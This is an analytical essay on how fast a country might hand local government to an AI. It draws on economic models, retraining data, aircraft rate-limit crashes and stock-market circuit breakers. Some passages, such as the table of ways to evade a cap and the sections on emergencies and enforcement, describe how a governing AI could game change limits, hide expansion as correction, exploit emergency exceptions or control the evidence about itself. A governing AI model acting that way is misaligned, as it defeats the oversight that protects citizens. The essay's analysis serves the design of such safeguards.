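Now suppose the town will know within a year whether it needs the hall. If it waits, it has a 30% chance of keeping a hall worth 30 and a 70% chance of selling for 10, which averages 16. That is 6 more than it gets by selling today, so the town should wait even if heating the hall for a year costs 5. The town is comparing only averages, so this holds even if it has no special fear of risk. But waiting is worthwhile only if the town will learn more by next year. Otherwise it pays for the heating and gets nothing in return.

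A government can also hand over some towns and keep the rest. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some of the 1974 conclusions need changing when a step can be partial. A partial step matters most when the step itself produces the information.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the same reasoning to a technology that could spread through a whole economy. Each sector can stay with the old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back.

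Let *O* be what a sector produces per year with the old technology and *N* what it produces with the new one. These grow at rates *g*_O and *g*_N. Let *μ* be the current probability that the flaw exists, *λ* the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it does, and *η* the chance that a sector is then trapped. Damage in a trapped sector is *h* times its output, where *h* is at least 1, and *ρ* is the discount rate. The sector should switch when

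*N* − *O* > *μλη* [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*_O) + (*h* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*_N)]

The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, *μλη* is the yearly risk of being trapped, and the bracket is a trapped sector's loss. The sector forgoes everything the old technology would have produced from then on and suffers damage that exceeds what the new technology produces. Dividing by *ρ* − *g* converts a growing yearly amount into its value today.

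In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the flaw has a 20% chance of existing, the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors would be unable to switch back. That makes the yearly risk 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or one in 200. Both technologies start out equally productive, so switching gains nothing at first and no sector should do it. As years pass without a disaster, the new technology becomes more productive than the old one, and people become more confident that the flaw doesn't exist. Sectors then switch one after another, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

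The example has the old technology improving by 2% a year, a discount rate of 4%, and damage of one to five times output. The formula then gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

| Years without a disaster | Probability of the flaw | If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | If it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
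| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |

From about year 22, the technology that improves faster should be less widespread, for two reasons. Damage grows with the technology's power, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

This result is sensitive to the discount rate. The 3.8% growth rate is very close to the 4% discount rate, so the formula divides the damage by 0.002 instead of 0.014, which makes it seven times as large. With a discount rate of 6% and everything else unchanged, the faster technology should reach every sector after about 24 years and the slower one after about 31. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that the result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. The case for adopting a technology gradually is therefore more robust than the case for slowing its adoption because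 it improves quickly.

The assumption that no news is good news is a bigger problem for slow harms, because in the model everyone notices the disaster when it arrives. If a harm takes 23.4 years to detect, as the decline in civic ability does, then 20 years without detecting it are no evidence that it hasn't begun. People should still put the probability of the flaw at 20% at that point, and should lower it to 8.4% only after about 43 years without detecting harm.

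The model also assumes that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. This is reasonable for some dangers, because researchers can study a system before its release. A country can also learn by watching its neighbours, but only if some of them use the technology.

### Learning by doing

The economist Joshua Gans argues that many harms from AI will appear only when people use it. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether an AI answers questions correctly, but not how millions of students will study once they all have one. Gans (2025) concludes in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that needing to use AI to learn about its harms generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

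His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period and also does damage *d* in each period if the technology is harmful, which has probability *μ*. If it is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of society that adopts it. A discount factor *f* reduces the value of the second period.

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, the discount factor is 0.9 and the probability of harm is 45%. Full adoption in the first period then loses 0.35 on average (1 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.35). A government that could not learn more about the harm would therefore not adopt the technology.

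If adoption is reversible, though, full adoption reveals the truth. In the 45% of cases where the technology is harmful, the government drops it and gets 0 in the second period. In the other 55% it keeps the technology and gets 1. The total is

−0.35 + 0.9 × (0.55 × 1) = 0.145

so full adoption is better than none, although the government expects to lose by it at first. If adoption is irreversible, the government learns exactly the same thing but can't act on it. In the harmful cases it is left with 1 − 3, or −2, and the total is

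−0.35 + 0.9 × (0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 2) = −0.665

Smaller steps don't help in the irreversible case, so the best choice is not to adopt at all.

In general, full reversible adoption pays when *b* − *μd* + *f*(1 − *μ*)*b* is positive, which means that *μ* must be below

(1 + *f*)*b* / (*d* + *fb*)

or about 49% with these numbers. (The payoffs are a safer guide than the formulas printed in Gans's January 2024 draft, which has a minus sign in this denominator and a misprint in the formula for irreversible adoption.) The payoffs give the following best choices for the first period:

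| Probability of harm | Nothing to learn | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full adoption | Full adoption | 59% |
| 35% | None | Full adoption | 46% |
| 45% | None | Full adoption | None |
| 50% | None | None | None |

When adopting a technology is irreversible, the prospect of learning more about its harms makes an optimistic government more cautious, because it may regret full adoption. The same prospect can make a mildly pessimistic government more willing to try partial adoption, which may reveal that the technology is safe.

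Small steps do badly in the model, even when they are reversible. At a 45% probability of harm, adopting at half scale loses 0.085 on average, because half the harmful cases go unnoticed and the government then extends the technology to everyone. This follows from the assumption that doubling adoption doubles the chance of discovering harm.

That assumption is wrong for a slow harm in the towns, because wider use gives researchers less information. They can detect the decline in civic ability after 6.4 years if only 100 towns change, but need 23.4 years if all of them do.

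Suppose a trial in 1% of the country reliably reveals any harm by the end of the first period, and the government adopts the technology everywhere only if it is safe. The trial itself causes almost no loss. The expected value is then about 0.49 if adoption is reversible and 0.48 if it isn't, compared with 0.145 and −0.665 for full adoption. Reversibility hardly matters with a trial because only 1% of the country has adopted the technology when the government learns whether it is safe.

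So Gans is right that people have to try a technology to discover such harms, but when a comparison can reveal them, this is a reason to start early on a small scale. He makes that case himself in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) likewise proposes a two-stage policy. A regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to release or needs a limited test, and then uses the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

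Some harms appear only at scale, so small trials miss them. A hundred towns under the AI can still hire experienced clerks from neighbouring towns, and their banks still accept other towns' permits. Neither is possible once every town has changed. A trial that finds no harm in 100 towns is therefore good evidence for expanding to 500, but much weaker evidence for expanding to 10,000.

Starting small also makes sense when the technology will soon be better. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install AI now, run a pilot or wait. An installed system captures only part of later improvements, because the firm has built its work around the old version. If that part is 30% and the firm learns nothing by installing, faster progress favours waiting over installing whenever the chance that adoption will pay later is above 30%. A pilot is better still if what the firm learns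 is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari is an investor writing about companies, and the model leaves out social harm, but a country that rebuilt its local government around this year's AI would also miss some of the later improvements.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

Learning by waiting and learning by doing usually happen together. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In the model, a developer chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and cannot scale it back. Evidence arrives as the scale grows and as time passes. Some evidence requires both, as when a side effect appears only in wide use and only after several years. A regulator can impose taxes, caps or any mixture of the two.

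The regulator knows no more than the developer and may know much less. It also doesn't know exactly what the developer wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that gives society the best result in the worst case, across everything the developer might know or want.

The answer is a policy called an adaptive speed limit. The regulator uses only its own information to work out how far it would scale up the technology at each date if it were in charge, and that level becomes the cap. The developer may stay below the cap without any tax or penalty, but may not go above it. The cap rises as reassuring evidence comes in and stops rising if the evidence turns bad.

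The first half of the proof is that no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own plan. The developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case no rule can do better than the plan.

The harder half shows that the speed limit always reaches this ceiling. A developer that goes as fast as the limit allows is carrying out the regulator's plan. By assumption, the developer is keener on the technology than society is, because it feels less of the harm or gets more of the gains. So if it goes slower than the limit, it must have seen bad news or expect useful news soon, and society does at least as well as under the plan.

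Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the number of possible scales is finite, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace. This is an advantage because a rule is of little use if it works only when politicians keep an inconvenient promise for twenty years.

The theorem does not determine how high the cap should be. That depends on the regulator's beliefs about benefits and harms, and a regulator with foolish beliefs will set a foolish cap. The guarantee also covers only average results, so bad luck can still cause great damage. The proof assumes that the technology is either good or bad, that the regulator can see how far it has spread, and that nobody can break the cap. Its most important assumption is that the regulator and the developer are different parties.

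The model assumes that the developer cares about harm to society, but too little. A governing AI that sees nothing wrong with the loss of civic ability would violate this assumption, but that matters less than it seems to. Such an AI would probably hand over towns as fast as the cap allowed, so society would still get the result of its own plan. Society would do worse only if the AI held back changes that were good for people.

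### When everyone has to adjust at once

Speed can do harm even when nobody has anything left to learn. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, compares two economies that automate the same jobs, one of them more quickly. Displaced workers need retraining, and instructors and places are limited. The number who complete it per year is

completions = *Z*(1 − e^(−1.26*U*/*Z*))

where *U* is the number of workers waiting or in training and *Z* is the most that the system can handle in a year. The 1.26 comes from American training records. It means that a worker in an uncrowded system needs a little under ten months.

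Suppose the towns' clerks lose their jobs and the country can retrain at most 10,000 a year. With 20,000 clerks in the retraining system, about 9,200 finish each year. If the number in the system stays at 20,000, clerks take more than two years on average to finish. Some will retire early or give up.

Levy Yeyati compares a transition in which automation takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level with one that takes 4.4 years. In the slower transition, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently, compared with 26% in the faster one. To make up for this, AI would have to raise productivity by a total of 7.2% if the value of free time to those who stop working is counted, or 12.0% if only market output is. Of the three outside estimates the paper uses for comparison (1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%), only the highest exceeds 7.2%, and none reaches 12.0%.

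Levy Yeyati fitted the 8% to American survey data, while the 26% is a prediction of the model. The capacity for retraining is also an assumption. If it doubled, the first break-even gain would fall to 3.4%. Expanding retraining can therefore be an alternative to slowing down, although training the instructors takes time.

Firms have little reason to consider how dismissing a worker affects other displaced workers. At the busiest point of the slower transition, each additional displaced worker costs the others in the system 1.29 years of average earnings by making them wait longer, and the firm that dismissed the worker pays none of that. A governing AI that cared about everyone affected could include this cost in its plans, and in that respect it might choose a better pace than a market would.

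### The cost of waiting

Delay harms people too, though we can rarely name them. Suppose the governing AI would prevent 1,000 deaths a year through safer roads and faster ambulances. If it is tested in 1% of the country for 6.4 years and turns out to be harmless, about 6,300 people will have died whom it would have saved elsewhere. To justify waiting, a government has to believe that it is avoiding harm at least as bad.

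There is reason to let some changes go faster than others. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the sectors where a new technology could do the least damage adopt it first. The AI could take over ambulance dispatch everywhere within a year and leave the councils until later, if it's possible to change one without the other.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most extreme estimate of the losses from delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If humanity could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay forgoes some hundred trillion potential human lives, even on a conservative estimate. Bostrom still concluded that preventing extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of those lives, while extinction loses all of them. By his calculation, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would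 justify a delay of more than ten million years.

That calculation counts people who might exist in the distant future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom counts only people alive today, and his result favours speed much more. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If it could cure ageing, people might live for about 1,400 years instead of another 40 or so, and building it would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

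The 97% figure applies to a choice between now and never, and the choice between this year and next is much closer. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, waiting another year saves lives on balance when it lowers that risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Whether it does depends on how people use the year. Bostrom favours moving quickly until the technology works, then pausing briefly before using it fully, which leaves some time to test the real system.

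All of this assumes an enormous benefit. A governing AI might justify a large gamble if it greatly sped up medical research, but not if it only mended potholes and sped up permits. Bostrom's earlier argument applies to the towns only if their loss became permanent and spread to the whole of civilisation. If the towns could recover within a generation or two, the harm would be serious but far smaller than extinction.

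Waiting also wastes time if people learn nothing from it. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, argues that the reason to pause is to learn during the pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who favour speed limits, judge with hindsight that the letter was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. The first reason is weaker, because a harm like the one in the towns could have started in 2023 and still be undetectable today.

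### When the technology is the government

In these models, someone outside the technology decides how fast it spreads. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner may be unable to withdraw the technology from some sectors, but can always decide about the others. If the technology is an AI that makes governing decisions, using it more can change who decides how fast it spreads.

Option value depends on somebody being able and willing to make the choice later. In the town hall example, waiting was worth 6 because the town would choose well once it knew whether it needed the hall. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that residents will still be making the decision next year, and that the AI will sell the hall if they are not. Waiting is then worth 3, which is less than the 5 it costs to heat the building.

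With a governing AI, the chance of being trapped would also rise with every town whose people forgot how to run a council. A country therefore can't count on the lower risk it measured when only a few towns had changed. In the example, the chance was fixed at 50% for each sector, however many others had switched. If it were 100%, the technology that improves by 2.6% a year should have reached 32% of sectors after 40 years instead of 78%.

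Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee depends even more on an outside authority. A developer who breaks their speed limit faces an infinite fine, but a government doesn't fine itself. An AI could still set its own limit and keep to it. If its values were good, the result might be excellent, since it would carry out a sensible plan with the best information available. But a speed limit is meant to protect people when the AI's values or beliefs are wrong, and in that case the limit it sets for itself will be wrong in the same way.

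An independent regulator would need its own information as well as its own powers. If every figure on the towns comes from the AI, people can rely on little except their initial beliefs. In Gans's example, where the probability of harm is 45%, nobody should adopt the change if there is no way to learn more about the harm. If a reliable trial can be run in 1% of the country, everyone should adopt it as soon as the trial finds no harm. People who can check the AI's effects themselves can therefore safely let it go faster, so an AI that is sure its reforms are good has a strong reason to help them check.

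## When would a limit on the speed of change help, and when would it harm?

A country that can't yet check what its governing AI is doing could limit the amount of change the AI may make each year. Such a rate limit is easy to state and doesn't require knowing which harms to expect. It can keep a hidden harm from reaching most of the country before anyone finds it. But if the limit also slows the correction, it can make the harm worse.

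### What could a law cap?

No single number measures how much of society a reform changes, so an AI could obey any simple cap and still change a great deal.

| What the law caps | How the AI could change more than the law intended |
|---|---|
| Towns handed over per year | Start with the largest towns, or introduce a permit format that the waiting towns must adopt too |
| Share of people affected per year | Count only people affected directly, and reorganise things everyone relies on, such as the land register |
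| Number of laws changed | Put everything into one long law, or reinterpret old laws without changing them |
| Size of a single step | Split one large change into fifty small ones |

An AI that simply looks for the best plan the rules allow will find plans like these. A cap on the share of people affected is probably the hardest limit to evade, provided that an independent office counts those people and includes anyone affected indirectly.

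The cap should also be a fixed amount rather than a share of total activity. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. One large seller was using a program that sold futures contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. When high-frequency traders began selling too, volume rose, so the cap let the program sell more just when it should have held sales back. A law that let the AI make a tenth of all changes to local rules would have the same fault, because every change a ministry made in response would let the AI make more.

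### Setting a cap for the towns

Suppose parliament wants at most a quarter of the towns to have changed by the time anyone detects a harm. Analysts watching the national index need 23.4 years to detect the decline in civic ability, so the cap would be about 1.1% of towns a year (25% ÷ 23.4).

This cap is self-defeating, because the 23.4-year wait applies only if every town is declining. If only a quarter are, the national average falls a quarter as fast, and the trend formula gives a wait 4^(2/3), or about 2.5, times as long, which is 59 years. By then, a cap of 1.1% would have let the AI take over nearly two thirds of the towns.

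Even the 59-year wait is right only if the whole quarter of towns changes on the first day. If towns change at a steady pace until a quarter have done so, an average of only an eighth are under the AI over the period. The trend is an eighth as strong as the original and takes four times as long to detect (8^(2/3) = 4). To keep the share to a quarter, parliament would have to cap the change at 0.27% of towns a year and wait 94 years for the evidence.

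A comparison between 100 towns under the AI and 100 with councils avoids this problem, because its strength doesn't depend on how many other towns have changed. It detects the decline after 6.4 years, so a cap of 3.9% a year is low enough.

| How the country looks for harm | Time until it can stop | Cap | Time to change every town |
|---|---|---|---|
| National index | 94 years | 0.27% a year | About 375 years |
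| 100 towns compared with 100 | 6.4 years | 3.9% a year | 26 years |
| The same, plus two years for parliament to act | 8.4 years | 3.0% a year | 34 years |
| The same comparison, if the harm has a latency of ten years and parliament acts at once | 16.4 years | 1.5% a year | 66 years |

The 3.9% cap makes the average town wait 13 years for quicker permits. Parliament could shorten the wait by raising the cap if the comparison shows no harm, as under the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed. Without a comparison, a cap low enough to protect the towns would be close to a ban.

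### How a limit can add delay

The effect of a cap depends on whether it limits the strength of a correction or how quickly the correction can change. Suppose the AI is restoring civic ability using ten-year-old surveys, and it responds so strongly to any shortfall that, without a cap, the swings would grow. If a law caps the correction at 5 points a year, the swings can't keep growing, because the AI can overshoot by at most 5 × 10 = 50 points before the surveys show that the shortfall has gone.

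Suppose the law instead limits how quickly the training programme may grow or shrink. If the programme restores 10 points a year and that rate may fall by only 1 point each year, the programme takes ten years to wind down. During that time it adds another 50 points, even though the AI already knows from the surveys that it should stop.

Limits on how quickly a control can move have contributed to several aircraft crashes. Pilots steer by moving surfaces such as the flaps on the wings and tail, and the hydraulics can move these surfaces only so fast. If a pilot moves the stick far and fast, the surface falls behind. When the pilot then reverses the stick, the surface keeps moving in the old direction until the commanded position comes back to where the surface is. The aircraft responds late, and a pilot who reacts by moving the stick further makes the lag longer.

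The lag follows from simple geometry. Let the pilot swing the stick back and forth evenly, asking the surface to move a distance *A* to each side. Let *R* be the distance that the surface can cover at top speed in a quarter of a swing. Once *A* is well above *R*, the surface is always moving at top speed and lags behind the command by an angle of

arccos(*R*/*A*)

where a whole swing is 360°. If the pilot asks for twice what the surface can deliver, the lag is 60°, or a sixth of a swing. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, write that the control system of an unstable modern fighter typically has a margin of 45°. Asking for about 40% more than the surface can deliver uses all of that up.

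A Saab JAS 39 Gripen crashed in this way at a display over central Stockholm on 8 August 1993. Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, published its findings in *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993). The pilot rolled out of a slow turn with a large stick movement, and the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, which increasingly delayed the aircraft's response to the stick. The pilot's corrections then became part of an oscillation, and within about 2.5 seconds the nose was swinging up and down too strongly for the control system to contain. The aircraft stalled too low to recover, and the pilot ejected. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), an American review of such accidents, cites an analysis that found the effective delay in pitch had risen from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8.

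The Gripen had a warning light for this condition. But its designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms from some sensors, without working out how the delay would affect each warning. The second spent waiting for better evidence was a large part of the time available, and the light came on after the pilot had lost control.

An American prototype fighter, the YF-22, crashed on 25 April 1992 as its pilot was climbing away from a low pass over a runway. Raising the landing gear made the controls much more sensitive than the pilot expected. The nose pitched up and down four or five times before the aircraft hit the runway, and the pilot escaped. Investigators found no malfunction. The recordings show the tail moving at its limit of 60 degrees a second almost throughout. One full swing took about 1.5 seconds. In a quarter of that time, a tail moving at its limit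 can travel about 22 degrees, and the recorded swings reached about 20.

The limits alone may not have caused these accidents. In the YF-22, the trigger was the sudden rise in sensitivity, or gain. The National Research Council notes that most recorded severe oscillations of this type involved surfaces moving at their maximum speed. But a large oscillation that began for another reason would also drive the surfaces to that speed. The Council writes that nobody has properly documented how the limits cause severe oscillations. The geometry nevertheless shows that the limits add delay, which a loop has to be able to tolerate.

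A gradual handover might not reveal the problem either. A US Navy team tested a backup control system for the F-14 that moved the tail at 10 degrees a second instead of 35. Knowing the danger, the pilot approached a tanker aircraft in small stages, and the F-14 handled very well until it was about five feet from the refuelling hose. On contact, it pitched so violently that it rose above the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees. Instruments on a later flight with the same problem showed that the pilot's stick movements had tripled in the last seconds, because fitting a probe into a basket takes more precision than flying in formation. A governing AI with a cap on its speed of change could likewise pass every stage of a gradual handover if no stage required an urgent correction.

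Saab kept the limits but changed how they worked. According to FlightGlobal, new filters limited stick movements as the control surfaces approached their top speed, and removed the delay when the pilot quickly changed direction. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) found in simulations of another aircraft that a similar design recovered much of the lost stability. A cap on a governing AI could likewise limit how fast a reform advances but let an order to reverse it take effect immediately.

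### Harms that grow by themselves

Turning back quickly matters most when a harm grows on its own. Let an error *x* grow at rate *a* if nobody does anything, and let a controller with gain *k* respond to a measurement that is *T* old:

*x*′(*t*) = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *T*)

The gain has to be larger than *a*, or the error outgrows the correction. To see what happens when it is slightly larger, look for a solution e^(*λt*), as before. This gives *λ* = *a* − *k* e^(−*λT*). When *λ* is small, e^(−*λT*) is about 1 − *λT*, and so

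*λ* ≈ −(*k* − *a*)/(1 − *aT*)

If *aT* is below 1, *λ* is negative and the error shrinks. If *aT* is above 1, the extra correction arrives so late that the error still grows. Mirkin shows that no other gain helps, so proportional feedback can stabilise such a system only if *aT* is below 1. The error must therefore grow by a factor of less than about 2.7 before the controller detects it. A controller that also responds to how fast the error is changing raises the limit on *aT* to 2.

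An epidemic is the standard example. Casella (2020) fitted a simple model to four outbreaks early in 2020 in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*. The last column below shows each outbreak's growth rate multiplied by the delay before infections appeared in reports.

| Outbreak | Doubling time just before lockdown took effect | Delay in reports | *aT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.3 days | 12 days | 1.9 |
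| Italy | 5.2 days | 9 days | 1.2 |
| France | 5.3 days | 12 days | 1.6 |
| UK | 5.8 days | 10 days | 1.2 |

All four are above 1, even without the two to four days that governments needed to decide and act. A government that tightened and loosened its rules in proportion to reported cases would therefore have lost control. Casella's own condition is stricter. It requires *aT* to be below 0.156, because nobody knew exactly how much each rule reduced infections. The total delay should therefore be less than about a quarter of the doubling time. With the delays of 2020, this was possible only if each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others. Casella admits that no theorem extends the limit to every possible policy.

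Strong, early measures avoid the problem by making the epidemic shrink, since a shrinking epidemic needs no fine adjustment. But they have to come well before hospitals are full. Known active cases peaked at eight times their lockdown-day number in Italy and ten times in France. If hospitals could cope with 80,000 active cases, Italy would have had to lock down at 10,000.

A cap on the speed of change would do serious harm in a fast-growing epidemic. Suppose infections double every five days, and full restrictions would make them halve every five days. If the government imposes the restrictions at once, infections after four weeks are about 2% of their starting level. If a cap forces the government to phase the restrictions in evenly over the four weeks, infections first rise to 2.6 times their starting level and then fall back to it by the end, when they are almost fifty times higher than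 they would be without the cap.

A cap on the strength of a correction can also make a large error impossible to fix while the cap holds. If an error grows by a fraction *a* each year and the correction can remove at most *v* a year, any error larger than *v*/*a* will keep growing. Suppose a shortfall in civic ability grew by 5% a year because people with few skills couldn't teach others, and the law allowed at most 2 points of repair a year. Once the shortfall passed 40 points, the country could no longer close it without changing the law.

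Nobody knows whether the loss in the towns would feed on itself in this way. If it grew by 5% a year, *aT* would be 1.2 without a comparison group, when detection takes 23.4 years, and 0.3 with one, when detection takes 6.4 years. Ordinary, step-by-step correction might therefore work only with a comparison group.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, draw a lesson for AI from epidemics, where closing a border does far more good before a disease has spread than after. They want AI regulators to be able to act early, quickly and on a large scale. A limit on the speed of change would prevent this if it applied to the regulators' own measures.

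### Pauses in financial markets

Stock exchanges have used speed limits for decades, with mixed results. During the flash crash, the Chicago exchange where the futures contract traded had a mechanism that paused trading when an imbalance of orders threatened to set off a chain of further sales. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through (IFM, 2011). The pause began at 2:45:28 p.m., when the contract was at its lowest price of the day, and lasted five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The program that sold 9% of volume kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

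The timing suggests that the pause helped, but it is hard to be sure, because a mechanism that switches on when prices have fallen very far will often precede a recovery that was coming anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short if important news broke. Real news gives people a reason to sell that lasts longer than five seconds.

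US regulators later added price limits for individual shares. Under the "limit up-limit down" rule, which came into force in 2013, a share may not trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The band moves with recent prices, so a share can still fall a long way, but not all at once. On 24 August 2015, when markets opened in turmoil, the rule caused nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in funds whose value depends on other shares. Traders then found it hard to tell what the funds were worth, so limiting each share's price separately did not keep the whole market orderly.

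China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From the start of 2016, a fall or rise of 5% in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and one of 7% closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January. On that second day, prices reached the 7% limit only one minute after the 15-minute pause ended, DW reported, and the day's trading was over within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. According to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), the regulator said the mechanism had amplified the market's swings. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the limits were too low and too close together.

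A common explanation is that investors who saw the closure coming hurried to sell while they still could. This is plausible but disputed, and the regulator said the mechanism was not the main cause of the slump. The towns could face the same incentive. If parliament announced that handovers would stop at 2,500 towns, mayors who wanted the AI might rush to be among them, and the country would reach 2,500 sooner than it would have without a limit.

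A short market pause can bring in the missing information because buyers need only seconds or minutes to notice a bargain. To do the same for a slow harm, a pause would have to last years, with someone measuring throughout.

### Slow to spread, quick to stop

If the law capped change in both directions at 3.9% of towns a year, the country would take 6.4 years to hand a quarter of its towns to the AI and another 6.4 to hand them back. In total, those towns would spend twice as many years under the AI as they would if they all got their councils back at once. The last towns would get their councils back almost 13 years after the handover began, close to the end of the 15-year reversal window.

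An asymmetric limit avoids this by capping the speed of only those changes that extend the AI's role or make it harder to remove. Stopping the expansion needs no preparation, so it can happen on the day of the alarm. Handing towns back should be as fast as is safe, but that may be slow, because a council that took over a town's bus network overnight, in January and without clerks, could do more harm in a week than the AI had done in six years.

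The law also has to define what counts as going back, or the AI could call almost any change a correction. For example, it could pass off closing the office that audits it as ending a wasteful programme. One workable test is whether people have already lived under the arrangement. Returning to last year's bus timetable would then qualify for the fast route, while a new timetable would have to wait even if it was supposed to be safer.

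Quick stops make false alarms more harmful. Suppose the monitoring system raises one false alarm every ten years of expansion, and each stops the expansion for two years while people investigate. The full change would then take about 31 years instead of 26. That delay is tolerable, but with ten such systems, each able to stop everything, the expansion would be on hold about two thirds of the time.

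An asymmetric limit, which makes it harder to leave old arrangements than to return to them, also favours whatever came first. This is harmful if the old councils were corrupt or the old roads deadly. The limit suits reforms with modest benefits and unknown harms.

### Emergencies

Any workable limit on the speed of change needs an exception for emergencies. If faster change would advance the AI's goals, that exception gives it an incentive to find emergencies. It might not have to invent any, because a system that monitors a whole country will always be able to point to a flood, a cyberattack or a failing hospital, and may honestly assess each as grounds for an exception.

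If an exception to the limit let the AI take over an extra 10% of towns in each emergency, a single emergency in the first 6.4 years would raise the share it had taken over by then from 25% to 35%. An emergency every five years would add an average of 2 percentage points a year to the cap of 3.9.

Parliament could reduce the abuse by having someone other than the AI declare the emergency, and by subtracting emergency handovers from later years' allowances. The AI would then get towns sooner in an emergency, but no more of them overall. An expiry date helps only if people let the emergency end. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979 that lapses each year unless the president renews it, and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades.

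### Who could enforce a cap?

A cap on a governing AI would be strongest if it did not rely on punishment. Suppose a handover has no legal effect until an independent office inspects the town and signs a document, and the office can sign no more than 390 a year. The AI may be able to prepare all 10,000 handovers in an afternoon, but banks, courts and clerks would ignore the unsigned ones. The office would also have an accurate count of the towns that had changed.

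This works only while those people remain independent. If the AI also runs the courts and pays the inspectors, the signature is a formality. Tired officials who receive 390 perfectly prepared files a year may also start signing without reading them, in which case the pace of change would stay the same but nobody would be inspecting the changes.

Rivals who accept no cap are a harder problem. A country that takes 26 years over a reform that its neighbour completes in one loses, on average, half of the benefit during that time. If the AI makes local government 10% cheaper, the loss is real but doesn't threaten the country's survival, so the country can wait. If the AI directs air defences or finds flaws in a rival's computer networks, even a few months' delay might be dangerous, and a government would probably abandon its cap at the first sign that a rival had none.

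An agreement between rivals could cover the changes that are easiest to see. A foreign government would soon notice if 3,000 towns lost their councils, but not if a ministry gave its AI wider powers through a software update. Even without an agreement, the cautious country can learn from a reckless neighbour, whose towns experience the AI's effects several years earlier. But it can do so only if the neighbour measures civic ability and shares the results, and a government that has just handed everything to its AI may not want to do either.

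## What would a reversibility requirement demand, and could it be met?

A limit on speed keeps an undiscovered harm away from most towns, but it doesn't help the towns that have already changed. A reversibility requirement could help those too, by allowing a governing AI to make a change only if people can undo it, for a stated time and at a stated cost. Nobody would have to predict which harm will follow. How much the requirement helps depends largely on what the law means by "undo".

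### What counts as undoing a change?

Parliament could repeal within a day the law that handed the towns to the AI. Repeal would not undo the law's effects, because residents would get their councils back without the civic ability to run them. The country could begin to rebuild that ability only if it had kept the means to choose again how the towns are governed, such as councils that still meet, clerks who know the work, permits that banks still accept, and an authority outside the AI that can order the return of control.

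A workable reversibility requirement would protect people's means to choose again and limit the damage that remains after they have used them. Requiring only that the act be reversible would rule out almost nothing, since a parliament can repeal almost any law. But the requirement couldn't cover every effect, because that would forbid most of what governments do, including vaccinating children.

### Disclosing, grading and expiring

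The oldest existing rule requires the least. The U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), as amended to July 2025, requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. The statement must list "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources". The older wording, which GovInfo reproduces, covered commitments of resources in general, but Congress narrowed it to federal resources in 2023.

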